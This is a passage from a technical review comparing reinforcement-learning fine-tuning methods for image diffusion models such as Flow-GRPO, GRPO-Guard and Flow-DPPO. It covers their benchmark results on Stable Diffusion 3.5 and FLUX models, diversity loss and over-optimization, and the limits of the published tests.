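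GRPO-Guard presents sample images as evidence that its method preserves diversity, but reports no diversity metric. Liu and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, and different seeds gave nearly identical images in a single style. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse, again with clipping unchanged.

McAllister and colleagues measured diversity with OneIG-Bench and found that it fell under all three of their rewards, fastest with PickScore and slowest with a reward based on a vision-language model's judgment of prompt alignment. When their method and Flow-GRPO reached the same reward, both had lost about the same amount of diversity, although the two algorithms update the model very differently.

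This suggests that diversity loss comes mainly from maximizing the reward. A policy trained only to maximize its expected score does best by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, and correct clipping would only slow its progress toward that point. McAllister and colleagues didn't test GRPO-Guard, so it could still preserve more diversity than either method. Testing this would require generating many images per prompt with Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard checkpoints that have the same PickScore, then comparing how much each checkpoint's images vary.

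## How the fixes compare in later tests

In 2026, two groups tested all or part of GRPO-Guard against replacements they were proposing. Ping and colleagues compared it with Flow-DPPO, which limits KL divergence. Wang, Priye and colleagues compared only its ratio correction, RatioNorm, with λ-Controlled GRPO, which standardizes the log-ratio. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so GRPO-Guard's good results in these papers deserve more weight than its bad ones.

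### Better on Stable Diffusion, worse on FLUX

Ping and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2. They generated 20,000 training prompts from GenEval2's template and tested the models on its 800 official prompts. Some runs maximized the GenEval2 score alone. Others also maximized PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score (a measure of how well an image matches its prompt), with equal weights.

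| GenEval2 score | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO | Flow-DPPO with CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, single reward | 12.4 | 56.6 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 84.1 |
| FLUX.2, single reward | 25.4 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 92.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev, single reward | 23.3 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| SD 3.5, several rewards | 12.4 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| FLUX.2, several rewards | 25.4 | 46.8 | 49.0 | 57.7 | 55.2 |

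GRPO-Guard scored 85.8 in the single-reward test on Stable Diffusion, the highest of any method. Both variants by Ping and colleagues scored lower, although the team describes them as the best in this setting.

These scores measure a narrow skill. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on GenEval2, about half of what the small Stable Diffusion model reached after training on prompts from the same template. To see how the training affected other images, Ping and colleagues used HPSv2 to score each model on PickScore's prompts, which the models had not trained on.

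| HPSv2 on unfamiliar prompts | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO | Flow-DPPO with CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, single reward | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
| FLUX.2, single reward | 0.230 | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.285 | 0.272 |
| FLUX.1-dev, single reward | 0.304 | 0.311 | 0.276 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| SD 3.5, several rewards | 0.210 | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.360 | 0.361 |
| FLUX.2, several rewards | 0.230 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.370 |

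In the last two rows, training also maximized HPSv2, so those rows test new prompts but not a new measure of quality.

GRPO-Guard beat Flow-GRPO in both Stable Diffusion comparisons and lost in all three FLUX comparisons. The results split the same way when the same prompts were scored with PickScore. GRPO-Guard did worst on FLUX.2 with a single reward, where its HPSv2 score ended well below the untrained model's. Its HPSv2 score also fell on GenEval2's own prompts, from 0.228 to 0.210, while Flow-GRPO's rose to 0.276. At least by this measure, GRPO-Guard over-optimized in a run where Flow-GRPO did not.

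GRPO-Guard moved FLUX.2 further from the pretrained model than Flow-GRPO did, but this didn't produce extra reward in the single-reward run, where GRPO-Guard's GenEval2 score was 1.7 points lower. Flow-DPPO reached about the same GenEval2 score as Flow-GRPO with less than a quarter of the KL divergence (0.00017 against 0.00077).

However, KL divergence is a poor guide to image quality in these runs. Flow-GRPO had a much larger divergence than Flow-DPPO but scored nearly as high on HPSv2. GRPO-Guard's divergence was only 1.4 times Flow-GRPO's, but its HPSv2 score was 40% lower.

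Ping and colleagues also trained FLUX.2 with classifier-free guidance, using GenEval2 as the only reward. Flow-GRPO scored 54.6, GRPO-Guard 78.8 and Flow-DPPO 87.4. But GRPO-Guard again moved the model further than Flow-GRPO did, this time by 20%.

Ordinary clipping with the CPS sampler scored 89.0 in the same test, higher than either GRPO-Guard or Flow-DPPO scored with Flow-GRPO's sampler. On Stable Diffusion with a single reward, changing only the sampler raised Flow-GRPO's score from 56.6 to 74.8. The sampler can therefore matter as much as the clipping rule. But training with CPS and ordinary clipping can still collapse, as it did at epoch 480 of a run on FLUX.2 with several rewards.

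GRPO-Guard's extra movement on FLUX.2 may come from centering the log-ratio. Lee and colleagues, who don't discuss FLUX.2, note that centering removes the part of the gradient that anchors the update to the old policy. This part pulls the mean back toward the old policy for samples with a positive advantage and pushes it away for samples with a negative advantage. The two effects roughly cancel when every sample contributes to the gradient, but clipping in Flow-GRPO drops mostly negative-advantage samples, which leaves a net pull back. By removing this unintended pull, GRPO-Guard may let the policy move further. This is only a hypothesis, because RatioNorm's tighter clipping also limits movement.

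### What limits the Flow-DPPO test

Ping and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every model, higher than in the GRPO-Guard paper. They set GRPO-Guard's clip range to 0.000004 throughout, citing the official recommendation, although the GRPO-Guard paper used 0.000002 for every reward except PickScore.

A higher learning rate and looser clipping could have hurt GRPO-Guard, but they don't easily explain why it did well on Stable Diffusion and badly on FLUX. The learning rate was three times the original on Stable Diffusion and only one and a half times the original on FLUX.

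Because both methods used the same learning rate here, a lower rate can't explain GRPO-Guard's 29-point gain on Stable Diffusion, though it could have explained GRPO-Guard's own results. Tighter clipping could still explain the gain. Flow-GRPO's clip range was 0.0001, and after allowing for RatioNorm's rescaling, GRPO-Guard's clipping was about 8 to 19 times tighter at the steps that Ping and colleagues trained on, assuming equal steps. The test includes no Flow-GRPO run with a smaller clip range.

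A bigger limitation is that Ping and colleagues added noise only in the first half of denoising. The test therefore leaves out the low-noise steps, where the left shift is largest and where GRPO-Guard's histograms showed the clipping imbalance. GRPO-Guard's gain on Stable Diffusion must have come from something it changed at the noisier steps, and tighter clipping is a likely candidate. For the same reason, its losses on FLUX don't show that correcting the ratio at low-noise steps is useless.

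Ping and colleagues also ran FLUX with a different noise schedule from GRPO-Guard's, using Flow-GRPO's schedule instead of DanceGRPO's constant σ.

The tables give one score per run, taken at the end of training, without error bars. The main experiments took about 90,000 GPU hours, so repeating them would be expensive. Ping and colleagues found that quality on unfamiliar prompts typically rose early in training and fell later. A method that learns faster can therefore look worse at the end because it passed its peak sooner. It would be fairer to compare the methods' HPSv2 scores when each first reached a given GenEval2 score, such as 80.

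### Text rendering and PickScore on Stable Diffusion

Wang, Priye and colleagues ran much smaller tests, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a single GPU with smaller groups and fewer batches than the original Flow-GRPO setup. They evaluated checkpoints between steps 40 and 80, chose each method's best checkpoint using 256 prompts, and tested it on 762 others.

| Result on 762 test prompts | RatioNorm, step 40 | λ-Controlled GRPO, step 80 | Difference |
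|---|---|---|---|
| Text-rendering reward | 0.5632 | 0.5831 | +0.0199 |
| Full text correct | 12.99% | 14.44% | +1.45 points |
| Continuous part of the text correct | 19.29% | 22.83% | +3.54 points |
| PickScore | 0.8283 | 0.8358 | +0.0075 (95% interval 0.0059 to 0.0092) |

The paper gives no margins of error for the text results on Stable Diffusion. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of images as independent gives margins of 3.5 percentage points for full matches and 4.1 for partial ones, so both differences could be due to chance. Because the methods used the same prompts and random seeds, a paired calculation might give narrower margins. On the 256 prompts used to choose checkpoints, RatioNorm had the higher average reward, 0.5744 against 0.5657, although λ-Controlled GRPO rendered more texts perfectly.

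Wang, Priye and colleagues also tested RatioNorm with an added penalty for exceeding a path-variance budget. This version scored 0.5501 on the test prompts, 0.0131 below RatioNorm alone. Its recorded path variance was about 1/47 of the budget for λ-Controlled GRPO. If it had the same budget, the penalty was nearly inactive, and most of the difference in scores came from random variation or from choosing a different checkpoint. The reported gain for λ-Controlled GRPO, 0.0199, is not much larger than that difference.

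The same penalty did work in a stress test on the miniature Stable Diffusion 3 model. It cut the path variance per coordinate at the last step from 0.998 to 0.166 and improved the compressibility reward with all three random seeds. A value near 1 means that the mean moved by about a full standard deviation of the noise in every coordinate. That squared shift is roughly 3,000 times as large as the one in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 text run, so ordinary updates may be too small to need the penalty.

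The PickScore result is clearer, as λ-Controlled GRPO scored higher on 61.3% of the test prompts and the interval excludes zero. But the interval covers only variation between prompts, and a second training run could produce a different result. Choosing the best checkpoint helped RatioNorm, whose score fell after step 40. On the prompts used to choose the checkpoint, λ-Controlled GRPO led by 0.0040 at step 40 and 0.0254 at step 80.

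Something other than excess path variance at the late denoising steps probably started RatioNorm's decline, although Wang, Priye and colleagues blame that variance. RatioNorm's score had already dropped from 0.8325 to 0.8266 by step 60, when its path variance was still about one-thirtieth of the budget. At step 40, λ-Controlled GRPO's path variance was 2.3 times the budget, yet its score was better than RatioNorm's.

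These experiments provide little evidence about over-optimization. Every score in the table uses new prompts but measures the same thing that training rewarded, so none would reveal damage to other aspects of the image. Training was also too short to reach the stage where damage appeared in earlier work. The text-rendering reward ended near 0.58, compared with 0.93 after 480 steps of GRPO-Guard. The Stable Diffusion tests don't include ordinary Flow-GRPO, so they can't show whether RatioNorm was better than leaving the ratio unchanged.

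### Ordinary Flow-GRPO holds up on FLUX

Wang, Priye and colleagues did include ordinary Flow-GRPO when they trained FLUX.1-dev on eight GPUs, with one random seed per method.

| Reward | Flow-GRPO | RatioNorm | λ-Controlled GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.8430 | 0.8383 | 0.8429 |
| Text rendering | 0.6434 | 0.6453 | 0.6606 |
| GenEval | 0.6545 | 0.6569 | 0.6538 |

On PickScore, λ-Controlled GRPO tied with ordinary Flow-GRPO (95% interval for the difference, −0.0013 to 0.0011) and beat RatioNorm by 0.0046 (0.0036 to 0.0057). The paper gives no interval for Flow-GRPO against RatioNorm, but Flow-GRPO led by 0.0047, so RatioNorm probably made the result slightly worse on these prompts. This agrees with the tests by Ping and colleagues, in which GRPO-Guard lost comparisons on FLUX. The PickScore result is weaker evidence against GRPO-Guard itself, because the description of RatioNorm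 as "empirical" leaves doubt about whether the code matched GRPO-Guard's formula.

The intervals for text rendering include zero, and the three methods are statistically indistinguishable on GenEval, perhaps only because none of them had learned much. Li and colleagues measured a GenEval score of 0.647 for untrained FLUX.1-dev and 0.943 after full-length training with Flow-GRPO. If the two groups' evaluations are comparable, the runs by Wang, Priye and colleagues raised the score by at most 0.01.

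Wang, Priye and colleagues consider the roughly tenfold drop in clipping with λ-Controlled GRPO their most stable finding across models. They acknowledge that the clip fractions are not directly comparable, because λ-Controlled GRPO rescales its ratios before counting them. λ-Controlled GRPO and Flow-GRPO finished with the same PickScore, so the difference in clipping had no visible effect on that reward.

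### RatioNorm inside other methods

*UniGRPO* (2026) includes RatioNorm in its training objective for Bagel, a model that writes out its reasoning before generating an image, but doesn't test the correction separately. The complete method scored 0.90 on GenEval, compared with 0.86 for Flow-GRPO with the same reasoning step. Because the complete method also trained the reasoning, the gain can't be credited to RatioNorm.

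An ablation in the same paper is more informative. Without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, and images developed unnatural, oversaturated textures. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem, and grid-like artifacts appeared by step 250. Training stayed stable when the penalty was instead the squared change in predicted velocity, weighted equally at every noise level. *UniGRPO* attributes the difference to the KL penalty being weak at noisy steps. These runs probably kept RatioNorm, since it is part of the standard objective, but the paper doesn't say. If they did, normalizing the ratio was not enough to prevent over-optimization.

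Limiting policy change within each batch may not be enough for Flow-DPPO either. In an ablation on FLUX.2 with several rewards and the CPS sampler, Ping and colleagues added a mild KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The penalty reduced early reward hacking on PickScore and HPSv2 and raised the final GenEval2 score.

Li and colleagues center the log-ratio in TMPO, which preserved more diversity than Flow-GRPO on all three of their FLUX tasks. Their main ablation removes the tree sampling, the changing branch points and the reward schedule, but not the centering, and TMPO's different training objective could account for the extra diversity. They don't compare TMPO with GRPO-Guard.

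The following table gives each method's best and worst results from the direct comparisons. HPSv2 scores are for unfamiliar prompts.

| Method | What it limits | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Averaged ratio of each sample | FLUX.1-dev, PickScore: 0.8430, against 0.8383 for RatioNorm | SD 3.5, GenEval2: 56.6, the lowest of six methods |
| GRPO-Guard | Normalized ratio, which tracks the raw shift of the mean | SD 3.5, GenEval2: 85.8, against 56.6 for Flow-GRPO | FLUX.2, HPSv2: 0.167, against 0.280 for Flow-GRPO |
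| λ-Controlled GRPO | Standardized ratio, plus the loss at steps over a path-variance budget | SD 3.5, PickScore: 0.8358, against 0.8283 for RatioNorm | FLUX.1-dev, GenEval: 0.6538, no better than Flow-GRPO's 0.6545 |
| Flow-DPPO | KL divergence at each latent | FLUX.2 with guidance, GenEval2: 87.4, against 54.6 for Flow-GRPO | FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2: 0.300, against 0.311 for Flow-GRPO |
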